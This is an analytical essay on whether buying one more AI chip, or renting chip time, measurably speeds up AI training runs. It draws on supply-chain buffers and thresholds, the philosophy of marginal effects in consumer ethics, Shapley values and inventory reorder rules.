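# Does buying one more AI chip bring AI training forward? Supply buffers, thresholds and marginal effects

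## The question and the steps between a purchase and a training date

AI developers train their models on specialised chips, and the number of chips a developer can get helps determine how large a model it can train and how soon. Buying such a chip, or renting time on one, can therefore bring the next large model a little closer. But stockrooms, factories with limited capacity, power connections, and managers who decide which team gets which machines all come between a purchase and a training run, and any of them can absorb the effect of the purchase or pass it on to somebody else. The question is how much a marginal purchase changes the training date, where a marginal purchase is one more than would otherwise have taken place, with all other buyers' plans unchanged.

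Three cases serve as examples. A hobbyist buys one GPU (a graphics processing unit, a type of chip first used to draw images for games that also suits AI) from a shop. A company rents a thousand GPU-hours from a cloud provider, which could mean one chip for six weeks or a thousand chips for an hour. A frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, adds a rack (a cabinet of servers, in this case holding 72 chips) to an existing order.

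The effect of each purchase depends on what would have happened without it. Without the hobbyist, the card would have stayed on the shelf until the next customer came, and the shop might or might not have reordered one card fewer. Without the rental, the cloud provider's machines, bought long before, would have stood idle or done another customer's work. The rack's effect is harder to determine because the manufacturer might have built one rack fewer, or the next buyer in the queue, possibly a rival developer, might have taken the rack.

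A counterfactual comparison between the world with the purchase and the world without it often gives a different answer from tracing where the chip went. A chip can be used in a training run without changing the run's date, because another chip would have been used instead.

### Chips, operations and training runs

An accelerator is a chip built for the huge amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called the TPU and Trainium. Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry and supplies much of the public data on these questions. A cluster is a group of accelerators wired together to share one job.

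In a training run, the cluster processes a large body of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A common approximation for a run's total FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

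The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need nearly 50,000 years to do that much computation at a third of its peak speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the cluster used for the run had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s.

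Because chips differ a lot in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal 2.3 million H100s. The measure is based on specifications, and chips with equal ratings can perform differently in practice.

Larger training runs have mostly produced better models, because the extra operations allow more parameters and more training text. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much training compute (the total computation in the run), release date and developer each accounted for scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute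 was associated with a 0.79 rise in the log-odds of the score, enough to raise a model from 50% to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and the top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the top model at the start.

These are associations, and there are other ways to improve a model. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for developer and release date. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT before breaking the pattern with GPT-5. A relation fitted to models whose compute differs by factors of thousands is also a poor guide to the effect of one chip. OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million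 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One more H100 would add less than a millionth to that, and no test would detect the difference in a model's score. It is more sensible to ask whether the extra chip would make a training run of a given size finish sooner.

### From order to run

Two kinds of obstacle, buffers and thresholds, recur in the steps between a purchase and a training date. A buffer is stock, spare capacity or flexible timing that can absorb a change in demand. A threshold is a level of demand or a number of chips at which a response, such as a new factory order or the start of a training run, happens all at once.

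**Component makers.** TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, making many on each silicon wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the rest of the chip. These manufacturers depend on equipment makers, above all the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI writes that output grows "only as fast as the slowest link". Stocks of finished memory and unused hours on a production line are buffers at this step, and a decision to equip another line is a threshold.

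**The chip designer.** Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, but one more order for a chip already on sale doesn't affect that work. The designer matters to a marginal purchase because it sells the chips and arranges their manufacture. Google arranges the manufacture of its TPUs through a partner, Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC. A designer with finished chips in stock can fill an order without having more made. If it reorders in batches, most purchases trigger no new production and an occasional one triggers a whole batch. Whether that batch offsets the purchases that trigger nothing is a separate question.

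**The server builder.** Evidence in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates suggests that most Nvidia servers come from companies such as Dell and Supermicro rather than from Nvidia itself. At this step, chips are sold in larger units. Nvidia's Blackwell chips usually come in 72-chip racks, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a price of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for one version. A buyer of whole racks who wants 80 chips must buy either 72 or 144.

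**The cloud or data centre.** The chip's buyer is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Chips also have to be installed after delivery before anyone can use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Both figures are inferred from past sales and an assumed delay, because nobody outside the companies has a direct count. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year. Chips in storage and idle machines in a rental fleet are both buffers. The threshold is usually electrical power, since a rack draws over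 100 kilowatts and a new building or grid connection can bring thousands of racks into use together.

Developers commit to buying computing capacity early. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing refers to capacity Anthropic had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. With that much notice, a developer that adds a rack today may order one fewer next quarter, in which case the purchase has changed only a delivery date.

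**Allocation inside the developer.** A developer can use its chips in several ways. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, the running of finished models for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training run, which produces the released model, took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer that can move chips between these uses has a large buffer of its own.

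**The training run.** A training run often needs a cluster of a certain size before it can sensibly start, so its start date may depend on when the last chips arrive. The chips may also be ready before researchers have decided what to train.

A purchase enters this chain partway along. For a new chip to be made, the purchase has to lead to orders further up, from the shop or data centre to the designer, and from there to TSMC and the memory makers. A chip then has to come all the way back down the chain to affect a training run, and either step can fail independently of the other.

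### Three questions under one phrase

The claim that buying chips "speeds up AI" can mean that the world ends up with more accelerators, that a particular developer finishes its training run earlier, or that the first run of that size by anyone happens earlier. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

More AI chips do not necessarily make a frontier training run happen earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing what people see in their feeds. An extra chip could easily go to one of these instead.

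Of the other two claims, one can be true and the other false when one buyer's gain is another's loss. Suppose factories are at full output, developer B is on course to finish a training run in March, and developer A is on course to finish one of the same size in June. A then buys a rack that B would otherwise have had, so A's run finishes slightly earlier and B's slightly later. The number of chips in the world is the same, but the first run of that size has been delayed. If A had been ahead, the same purchase would have brought the first run forward. Evidence that a developer trained sooner because it bought more chips is therefore not, by itself, evidence about when anyone first reaches that scale. The date at which AI reaches a given capability also depends on research ideas and on what happens to the model after the run.

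### The calculation

For a single developer's run, the steps reduce to one product:

*advance in the run's date = (net change in the developer's chips) × (fraction that can be powered) × (fraction given to the run) × (time saved per chip)*

The **net change in the developer's chips** is the number it has in time for the run, minus the number it would have had without the purchase. It depends on pass-through, the number of extra chips that manufacturers eventually produce for each extra chip bought, and on displacement, which happens when one buyer's purchase leaves another with fewer chips or with the same chips later. The developer's own rack might add 72 chips, or none if the developer cuts a later order by the same number. When somebody else is the buyer, the net change can be negative. For example, the company that rents a thousand GPU-hours may be using machines that a developer would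 have rented. Even the hobbyist competes indirectly with developers, because the companies that make memory for AI chips also supply it for gaming hardware.

The **fraction that can be powered** is the share of the *extra* chips that will have everything they need to run once delivered, including electricity, a building, cooling, network cables and people to install them. It may be one at a site with spare power, but at a site already at its limit it is zero until the next power connection, regardless of how many existing chips are running.

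The same caution applies even more strongly to the **fraction given to the run**. The 10 to 23% figures from Denain and Wu are average shares of spending, so they may not be right for the next chip, which a developer might give to customers in a busy month and to the final run in another. If the run is waiting for the results of experiments, a chip used for those experiments can also bring the run forward, and in that case it should count toward the fraction.

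The **time saved per chip** depends on what limits the run. If the developer has fixed the number of operations in advance, the run's duration is that number divided by the cluster's working speed, and adding one chip to a cluster of *N* equal chips shortens the run by about 1/*N* of its length. The chip saves no time if the developer keeps the schedule and trains a slightly larger model instead, or if the run is waiting for data or a decision.

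Because the factors multiply, the whole effect is zero if any one of them is zero. They also move together, which makes multiplying their averages risky. In a shortage, developers have work for every chip they can get, so the fraction given to the run and the time saved may both be high. But the factories are probably already at full output, so a purchase mostly moves chips between buyers. When chips are plentiful, manufacturers can respond more easily to an extra order, but a developer gains less from having one more chip. If this is the usual pattern, the product of the averages will overstate the effect. It is safer to calculate the effect separately for each state of the market, then find the expected effect by weighting each result by that state's probability and adding them up.

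## Thresholds and the expected effect of one purchase

Moral philosophers have argued since at least 1980 about whether a person who objects to factory farming has a reason not to buy one chicken, when no farmer will notice the sale. As with chips, the question is whether an occasional batch order makes up for all the sales that trigger nothing. The arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's view of eating meat.

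### A small chance of a large order

Peter Singer claimed in *Animal Liberation* that becoming a vegetarian reduces the number of animals farmers breed. Critics objected that losing one customer out of millions is too small a change to affect production. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), Singer accepted this but replied that a large enough group must still make a difference, so there must be thresholds at which one fewer farm starts up. If one vegetarian in 10,000 pushes demand below such a threshold and saves 100,000 birds, then each vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds, which Singer considered as good as saving ten for certain.

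Kagan (2011) worked the argument through with a butcher. Chickens come in crates of 25, and the butcher orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Out of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes 25 more chickens. A customer who has no idea how many the butcher has sold since his last order therefore has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens, which is an expected effect of one chicken. For a batch of any size *T*:

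*expected effect = (1/T) × T = 1*

A larger batch makes one purchase less likely to trigger an order, but makes the order bigger in the same proportion. The batch size therefore cancels out of the expected effect, so Kagan didn't need to know it.

The result rests on two premises. The first is that the butcher orders as many chickens as he has sold. If he ordered only 20 for every 25 sold, the expected effect would be 0.8. The second is that the customer doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that is yellow when the butcher has sold 24 chickens and green when he has sold fewer. A customer who sees green knows that her purchase will have no effect, and one who sees yellow knows that it will trigger an order for 25 chickens. The answer "one" is right only for a customer who can't see the light, or as Kagan puts it, "absent any special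 information to the contrary". Singer sets the same condition when he says his reason holds as long as he has "no idea" whether his own decision is the one that matters.

### Richard's T-shirts

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) gives an example in which the buyer does have some idea of how close sales are to a threshold. Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, far more than he needs. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and his neighbour buys the rest to burn in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month instead of 20,000.

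Crossing the threshold would produce 5,000 extra shirts. A customer who knows Richard's business knows that her chance of being the one who crosses it is far lower than the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning implies. Her purchase triggers the larger print run only if everybody else buys exactly 18,000 shirts that month, and sales have never come within 2,000 of that.

Budolfson gives no figure beyond "essentially zero", but we can calculate one by assuming a distribution. For illustration, if Richard's monthly sales follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is 0.00000006 shirts. This estimate is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where years of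 ordinary months provide no evidence. If there is also a 1% chance of a freak month, in which a celebrity wears the shirt and sales could land anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, the expected effect rises to about 0.0025, which is some 40,000 times larger but still far below one.

So the existence of thresholds does not imply that the expected effect is about one. Budolfson also thinks real supply chains are enough like Richard's business that the expected effect in them is not about one, a separate claim that is much harder to establish. He argues that there is slack at every stage. For example, meat that passes its date in a wholesaler's locker goes to a dog food plant. He thinks the reliability of this slack matters more than its size. If a buyer can be sure that some buffer separates current demand from the next threshold, the chance of crossing that threshold quickly becomes tiny, as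 the chance of casting the deciding vote does when one candidate has a safe lead.

One of Budolfson's examples undermines his argument. Alastair Norcross argued in 2004 that if the industry breeds 250,000 fewer chickens for every 10,000 people who give up chicken, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a very large effect. Budolfson replaces chicken with electricity and treats the result as absurd, because the effect of one household's lights is too small for any power station to measure. But a grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to match consumption more or less continuously. An effect can therefore be about as large as the purchase that caused it, even when it is too small to measure.

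### The general rule

Both the butcher and Richard are instances of one formula, which Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, set out in an appendix. Let *P(n)* be the probability that everybody else buys *n* units, and let *F(n)* be the number that producers can be expected to make if total purchases are *n*. One more purchase moves the total from *n* to *n* + 1, so

*expected effect = sum over all n of P(n) × [F(n + 1) − F(n)]*

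When production changes only at thresholds, the difference in brackets is zero everywhere except just below a threshold, where it equals the jump in production. The sum shrinks to

*expected effect = sum over thresholds of P(other demand stands just below the threshold) × (size of the jump)*

The formula assumes only the total matters, not who buys or where. It also assumes that the number of other purchases is independent of how producers would respond to them. Kagan's answer follows if the jumps are as large as the gaps between thresholds and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap.

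Eliot Michaelson's *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* shows how an uneven distribution changes the expected effect. In its example, a butcher orders 25 chickens once he has sold 23 in a day, and the number he sells to other customers is the total of two twelve-sided dice. Michaelson concludes that the days on which one purchase triggers an order will be "exceedingly rare". But three of the 144 possible rolls add up to 22, so the expected effect is still 3/144 × 25, or about half a chicken, which is half what it would be with an even distribution.

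Suppose a chip manufacturer adds capacity in blocks of 100,000 chips a year, with thresholds at 1,000,000, 1,100,000 and so on. Expected demand is 1,050,000, midway between two thresholds, and follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10,000, both thresholds are five standard deviations away. The chance that one more purchase crosses a threshold is about 3 in 10 billion, and multiplying that by 100,000 chips gives an expected effect of 0.00003 chips per purchase. If the standard deviation is 50,000, the nearest thresholds are one standard deviation away. The chance is then just under 1 in 100,000, and the expected effect is about 0.99 chips.

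The same calculation for a few other cases, including one in which expected demand sits right at a threshold, gives these results:

| Standard deviation of demand | Extra chips per purchase, demand expected midway between thresholds | Extra chips per purchase, demand expected at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| 20,000 | 0.18 | 1.99 |
| 30,000 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

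The estimate changes over a narrow range of standard deviations. A forecaster whose standard deviation is a tenth of a block can ignore the purchase if demand is midway between two thresholds, while one whose standard deviation is half a block should use Kagan's answer almost unchanged. Good information can also raise the estimate, as the right-hand column shows. Averaged over every position between two thresholds, the effect is one at any standard deviation. A buffer therefore justifies a low estimate only for a forecaster who knows that demand is at a position where the effect is below average.

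The figure of 0.00003 has the same weakness as the one for Richard. Suppose the forecaster allows a 5% chance that her model of demand is wrong, in which case demand could be anywhere across several blocks. Her expected effect is then about 0.05, nearly all of it from that 5% chance. Isaacs and colleagues found something similar for a fictional restaurant chain devised by the philosopher Andrew Chignell. Although the chain's monthly order had not changed in ten years, they calculated an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens for each chicken's worth of sandwiches.

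Uncertainty about where the thresholds lie also matters. If it is independent of the uncertainty about demand, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. If a forecaster's standard deviation is 10,000 for demand but 50,000 for the thresholds, the combined figure is about 51,000, and the expected effect is again 0.99. For a buffer to defeat the argument, a buyer must know the distance between demand and the nearest thresholds to within a small fraction of a block, and that distance must be large compared with her remaining uncertainty. She must also have reason to think that this period's purchase won't count toward a threshold in the next.

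Published forecasts matter for large, rare steps in chip capacity but hardly at all for small ones. Suppose, again as an illustration, that buyers take 10 million chips a year. A block of 100,000 is 1% of that, so a standard deviation of a tenth of a block would need a forecast accurate to about 0.1%. Chip companies publish sales forecasts and their largest customers announce spending plans, but these are very unlikely to be anywhere near that accurate. If a block is instead a new production line that makes a million chips a year, a standard deviation of 2% of demand is only a fifth of a block, and the midway effect falls to 0.18.

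Having few large buyers causes a different problem. Suppose there is an even chance that one developer signs a contract for 200,000 chips. Total demand will be about 1,050,000 without the contract and about 1,250,000 with it, with a standard deviation of 10,000 in each case. The expected effect of one more purchase is still 0.00003, because demand is centred midway between two thresholds in both cases. The pattern in the table would suggest an effect of one, because the overall standard deviation is about 100,000, a whole block. When a handful of orders make up most of the total, a forecaster needs to know the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

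In this example, an order for 100,000 chips from one of the largest buyers always crosses exactly one threshold, whatever the current level of demand, so it adds one chip for each chip bought. The uncertainty is about small purchases, such as the hobbyist's card or the single rack of 72.

### Does a buffer forget the sale?

Budolfson stipulates in a footnote that Richard's paper shirts disintegrate after a month, so no stock carries over. A sale in March therefore can't bring Richard closer to the threshold in April.

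McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, think most goods are different. If a shopper decides not to buy a chicken, the grocer may still place the usual order that day, but will have one more chicken in stock when deciding on the next order or the one after. A purchase stays in the inventory count and contributes to some later threshold, unlike a vote, which has no further effect if it fails to swing the election. They describe checkout systems that record each sale and reorder automatically, and argue that thin profit margins force grocers and farmers to minimize waste.

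They also separate two things that Budolfson calls buffers. One is stock that customers have to use up, such as a warehouse of eggs that the owner restocks only when it is nearly empty. The warehouse load is then the batch in Kagan's argument. The other is waste that stays the same whatever customers do, so it absorbs no purchases. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with two grocery stores. Each month, Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell, most of which end up as dog food or in the bin. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but one more expected sale raises each store's order by one. Richard's buffer absorbs purchases because his print run stays the same over a wide range of sales, not because the buffer is large.

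Budolfson's best answer is that some goods really are like paper shirts. Meat spoils, so once the surplus has gone to the dog food plant, the grocer starts the next week with the same stock he would have had anyway. Whether the missing sale shows up in his records and changes his next order is then an empirical question, as Budolfson said all along. McMullen and Halteman agree that the size of the effect is "economically contingent" and dispute only the facts.

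The argument suits chips better than chickens. A GPU that nobody buys in March is still for sale in April, so a purchase in March leaves the shop or distributor one unit closer to reordering. The details depend on the reorder rule, but earlier purchases of a durable product normally affect later stock levels. The exceptions include cloud computing time, which can't be sold later if nobody rents it, and chips still in stock when a better model arrives, which may sell at a discount or not at all.

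### Do buyers know where they stand?

McMullen and Halteman estimate the chance of crossing a threshold. A large chicken grower raises about 329,000 birds a year, or roughly 900 a day, and they suppose that the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay a shipment to one grower by a day. A customer then has about a 1 in 900 chance of changing the number of chickens by 900. Budolfson could fairly reply that the industry figures support only the size of the change. The 1 in 900 chance comes from assuming that the customer has no idea where the threshold is, which is the assumption in dispute.

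*Consequentialism and Collective Action* defends the assumption. Hedden argues that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them, and that Kagan's argument never required them to be close together. A buyer would need detailed evidence about how the buffers work and how much everyone else will buy to know that her purchase is far from a threshold. Budolfson stipulates that Richard has this evidence. Hedden thinks that in the real chicken market even industry experts couldn't say roughly where the thresholds are, especially over the long run. He concedes that a buyer who did have the evidence would usually find her expected effect close to zero, and occasionally much larger.

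Hedden raises a good answer to this in a footnote. A buyer who knows neither the level of demand nor the location of the threshold might still know that they are far apart, because the producer deliberately keeps them apart. Richard, for example, prints 20,000 shirts so that he won't run out. Hedden replies that nobody can do this for chickens, because many farmers operate independently and none of them controls world output.

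That reply doesn't work for AI chips. TSMC and three memory makers dominate production, so a single capacity plan can cover much of the world's supply. If the planners deliberately keep a margin above forecast demand, an outsider can be fairly confident that one more purchase won't exhaust it, even without knowing the numbers. But a manufacturer that builds only when customers have filled its existing capacity keeps demand close to the threshold, and the effect of a purchase could then be above one. Which of these describes the chip industry in a given year is an empirical question that the philosophical argument can't settle.

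The dispute is also about the size of the jump. Budolfson argues that even if a purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would barely respond, because they tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow. Hedden answers that lower profits this year affect how much ranchers can invest the next. McMullen and Halteman add that the response comes from the producers closest to giving up, who lose a contract or sell their land while everyone else carries on as before. This is persuasive for farming but applies poorly to chips, because there are not many small chip manufacturers close to leaving the business, and any long-run response has to come through a few companies' decisions about new capacity.

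Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, disputes the other thing the buyer is supposed to know. Budolfson's case works only if total consumption is stable or otherwise easy to predict, and Chappell doubts that it is when social movements are urging people to change their habits. Budolfson can reply that such movements grow slowly and that meat sales change little from month to month. That reply wouldn't work for AI chips, which have had nothing like Richard's many years of steady sales. Of the arguments that the buyer is ignorant, this one seems to me to apply best to chips.

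Chappell also responds to critics of consequentialism (the view that only the consequences of acts matter morally), who say that the theory fails by its own standards if it excuses each person while condemning what they do together. Chappell argues that a deep buffer creates no such conflict. Suppose 40,000 people would have to abstain to use up the buffer, but only 5,000 would ever be willing to. The 5,000 would achieve nothing even as a group, so the theory's verdict is the same for the individual and the group. If 60,000 were willing, the group could cross the threshold, but then no member could be so confident that her own choice was irrelevant. Budolfson might answer that the relevant group is all consumers, whose combined choices plainly matter. Either way, the argument doesn't affect a forecast, because whether a moral theory is consistent has no bearing on whether a purchase changes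 chip production.

Norcross (2020) argues that a purchase almost always has some chance of an effect, if only by influencing what the buyer or other people do later. He is surely right, but Budolfson claimed that the chance was too small relative to the size of the jump, not that it was zero.

### From a million purchases to one

Isaacs and colleagues try to avoid the question of thresholds. They start from the effect of a large change in demand, which economists can measure. Norwood and Lusk's estimate for chicken implies that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra birds. The increase is less than a million because extra demand raises the price and some other customers buy less. The average effect of one extra purchase is therefore about 0.76 birds. The remaining question is whether the effect of a single purchase could be far below this average.

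They give two reasons for thinking it usually isn't. They call the first parity. A million extra chickens bought across the United States in a week would come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand a week. It would be strange if the effect of buying one chicken in one town depended heavily on whether people in distant towns had bought two or three more. So the first purchase in the million should count for about as much as the others.

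The second reason is uncertainty, and it holds even if production responds to demand in large, irregular jumps. Nobody knows to the nearest million how many chickens Americans will eat this year. Isaacs and colleagues take a normal distribution centred on 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million. The probability that demand falls within any particular span of one million is then at most 0.04, a quantity they call the tightness of the distribution. They prove that the effect of one purchase can't fall below the average effect of many by more than the tightness times an upper limit on how strongly production could respond, which they set at two birds per purchase:

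*0.76 − (0.04 × 2) = 0.68*

They warn against taking the 0.68 literally and conclude that the effect of buying one chicken is "somewhat less than one, but not negligibly small".

Long supply chains don't much change the expected effect of one purchase. Budolfson thinks the signal from one purchase won't be passed on through so many stages. Isaacs and colleagues reply that if each of two stages passed on only 10% of order changes, the effect of one purchase would fall by a factor of a hundred, but so would the effect of a million. Since a million purchases do have a large effect, the stages must pass on more than that.

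This is the strongest reply to Budolfson, and I think it succeeds for chicken. His best answer is to deny parity by arguing that the whole market works like one enormous version of Richard's shop. Isaacs and colleagues accept that parity would fail in such a market, but they say the real market is closer to a million independent shops than to a single shop, though not identical to either.

The chip market is closer to the single shop. The uncertainty argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the number of producers, but the 200,000-chip contract shows how a few large orders can keep a distribution concentrated even when its range is wide. The bigger gap is that the argument starts from a measured figure, 0.76, and without a comparable measurement for AI chips, we can't infer the effect of one purchase from the effect of many. If factories are already producing all they can, even a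 very large order may add no chips for a year or more, in which case the average effect per buyer is also zero over that period.

### Marginal contribution and shared responsibility

Some people find the focus on marginal effects evasive, because they think that if buyers together make something happen, each of them is responsible for part of it.

Suppose a training run needs 100 lots of chips and 110 buyers each supply one lot. If any one buyer dropped out, the remaining 109 lots would still be enough, so each buyer's marginal contribution is zero. The contributions therefore add up to zero, even though the run took place. If there are exactly 100 buyers, losing any one of them would prevent the run, so each has a marginal contribution of one whole run. The contributions then add up to 100 runs, although only one took place.

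The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, avoids both oddities. If the 110 buyers arrive one at a time in random order, the run becomes possible when the hundredth arrives, and that buyer gets the credit. A buyer's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. Each of the 110 is equally likely to be the hundredth, so each gets 1/110, and the shares add up to one run.

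Some ethicists want a measure of this kind because they don't think people should escape responsibility by acting in large enough numbers. In *A Vegetarian Philosophy*, Singer borrows Jonathan Glover's story of bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers end up hungry. Singer concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. The story differs slightly from the case of the 110 buyers, because each bandit removes 100 beans, while each surplus buyer changes nothing about the run. Katz goes further and argues that a purchase can help cause a harm that would have happened without it.

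Kagan gives a reason not to make decisions by dividing credit equally among the people who contributed. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, and the fifth could instead have saved one stranger alone. If she joins the group, she saves no one extra and the stranger dies. Equal division still credits her with five lives, so it favors joining the group over saving the stranger.

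A forecast needs the marginal contribution for the same reason. It has to show whether the run would have started on a different date if one buyer had stayed away, and with 109 lots left, the date would have been the same. Giving that buyer 1/110 of the credit doesn't mean that the run would have started 1/110 later, or been 1/110 smaller, without her.

The two measures are equal when a buyer thinks that every number of other suppliers, from 0 to 109, is equally likely. Before the others have decided, her expected marginal contribution is the probability that exactly 99 of them will supply one lot each. With equal weights, that probability is 1/110, the same as her Shapley value. This is the same assumption of ignorance as in Kagan's butcher counter example, and it is reasonable only if she has no better information about the other buyers. Once she learns that at least 105 others have already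 signed, her expected contribution is zero, but her Shapley share of the run is still about 1/110.

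## How inventories and reorder rules absorb or pass on a sale

When the hobbyist buys a GPU, the shop has one card fewer than it otherwise would. Whether a factory makes a replacement depends on how the shop, its distributor and the chip's designer reorder. Under the ordering rules that operations researchers study most, one extra sale eventually leads to one extra unit being made, but that unit may come late, and for a while there may be more than one extra unit. A sale can also go unreplaced for several reasons.

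### Why sellers hold stock

David Simchi-Levi's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to Stochastic Inventory Models and Supply Contracts* (2002), explain why a warehouse needs stock. Replacements take time to arrive, so the warehouse must have enough to serve customers during this lead time. It keeps some extra, called safety stock, in case demand during that time is higher than expected. Orders also have fixed costs, so it is cheaper to buy in batches. Procter & Gamble estimated that each customer invoice cost it $35 to $75 to process, according to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a 1997 article by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang.

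The usual formula for the stock level at which to reorder is

*reorder point = (average demand × lead time) + (z × standard deviation of demand × √lead time)*

The second term is the safety stock, and *z* is a number from the normal distribution that rises as the seller becomes less willing to run out. Simchi-Levi gives the example of a distributor that sells 44.6 units in an average week, with a standard deviation of 32.1 and a lead time of two weeks. The distributor accepts a 3% chance of running out before a delivery arrives, so *z* is 1.88. It expects to sell 89.2 units during the lead time and keeps another 85.3 as safety stock, so it reorders when it has about 175 units left, or 3.9 weeks of average sales.

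Nearly half of that is safety stock, but the distributor wants to keep this reserve at its intended size, so it replaces whatever it uses. As with ProdigalCo's surplus chickens, the size of the reserve makes no difference. In another of Simchi-Levi's examples, merging two warehouses reduces the average stock of a fast-selling product by 26%, but the merged warehouse still has to buy one unit for each unit it sells.

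### Ordering a fixed quantity

Under one common rule, the seller orders a fixed quantity *Q* whenever its stock falls to a level *s*. "Stock" here includes units on order, because otherwise the seller would keep ordering while it waited for them to arrive.

Suppose a distributor sells ten GPUs a day and orders 100 whenever its stock falls to 40. It has 103 today, so the 63rd sale from now will trigger an order. If the hobbyist buys a card, the stock falls to 102, which doesn't trigger an order. But now only 62 more sales are needed, so the order goes out one customer sooner, or about a tenth of a day. The order brings the stock back up to 140 with or without the hobbyist's purchase, so every later order also goes out about a tenth of a day early.

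The purchase's effect on the number of chips is the difference between the total ordered by a given later date with the purchase and the total without it. On most dates the difference is zero. It is 100 chips if the date falls in the tenth of a day between when an order goes out early and when it would otherwise have gone out. There is one such gap every ten days, so the gaps take up a hundredth of the time. Averaged over all later dates, the purchase adds 1/100 × 100 = 1 chip.

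The batch size cancels out, as it did for Kagan's butcher, but this result holds even if the buyer knows more. A hobbyist who could read the distributor's stock records would know that the purchase triggers no order today. They would still have to expect one extra chip by next year, because nobody can forecast a year of sales closely enough to say whether a given date will fall in a gap. A customer can learn about the butcher's next order from the green light over Kagan's counter, but not how much he will have ordered a year from now.

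The distributor's records would settle whether a purchase can lead to another chip by next week. If the distributor isn't due to reorder for a month, it can't. Stock delays the response to a sale, sometimes past the date that matters, but doesn't cancel it. A supplier that also reorders in batches adds its own delay, but each sale still adds one chip on average.

### Ordering up to a forecast

Other sellers order at regular intervals and buy enough to bring their stock up to a target. If the target never changes, each order equals the sales since the previous order, so one extra sale adds exactly one unit to the next order. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives four conditions under which a constant target is best: the seller doesn't use past sales to forecast, the supplier can always deliver any quantity after a fixed lead time, placing an order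 has no fixed cost, and the purchase price stays the same.

If any of these conditions fails, orders tend to vary more than sales do. Procter & Gamble's executives called this the bullwhip effect after examining orders for Pampers. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a good deal, and the company's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more.

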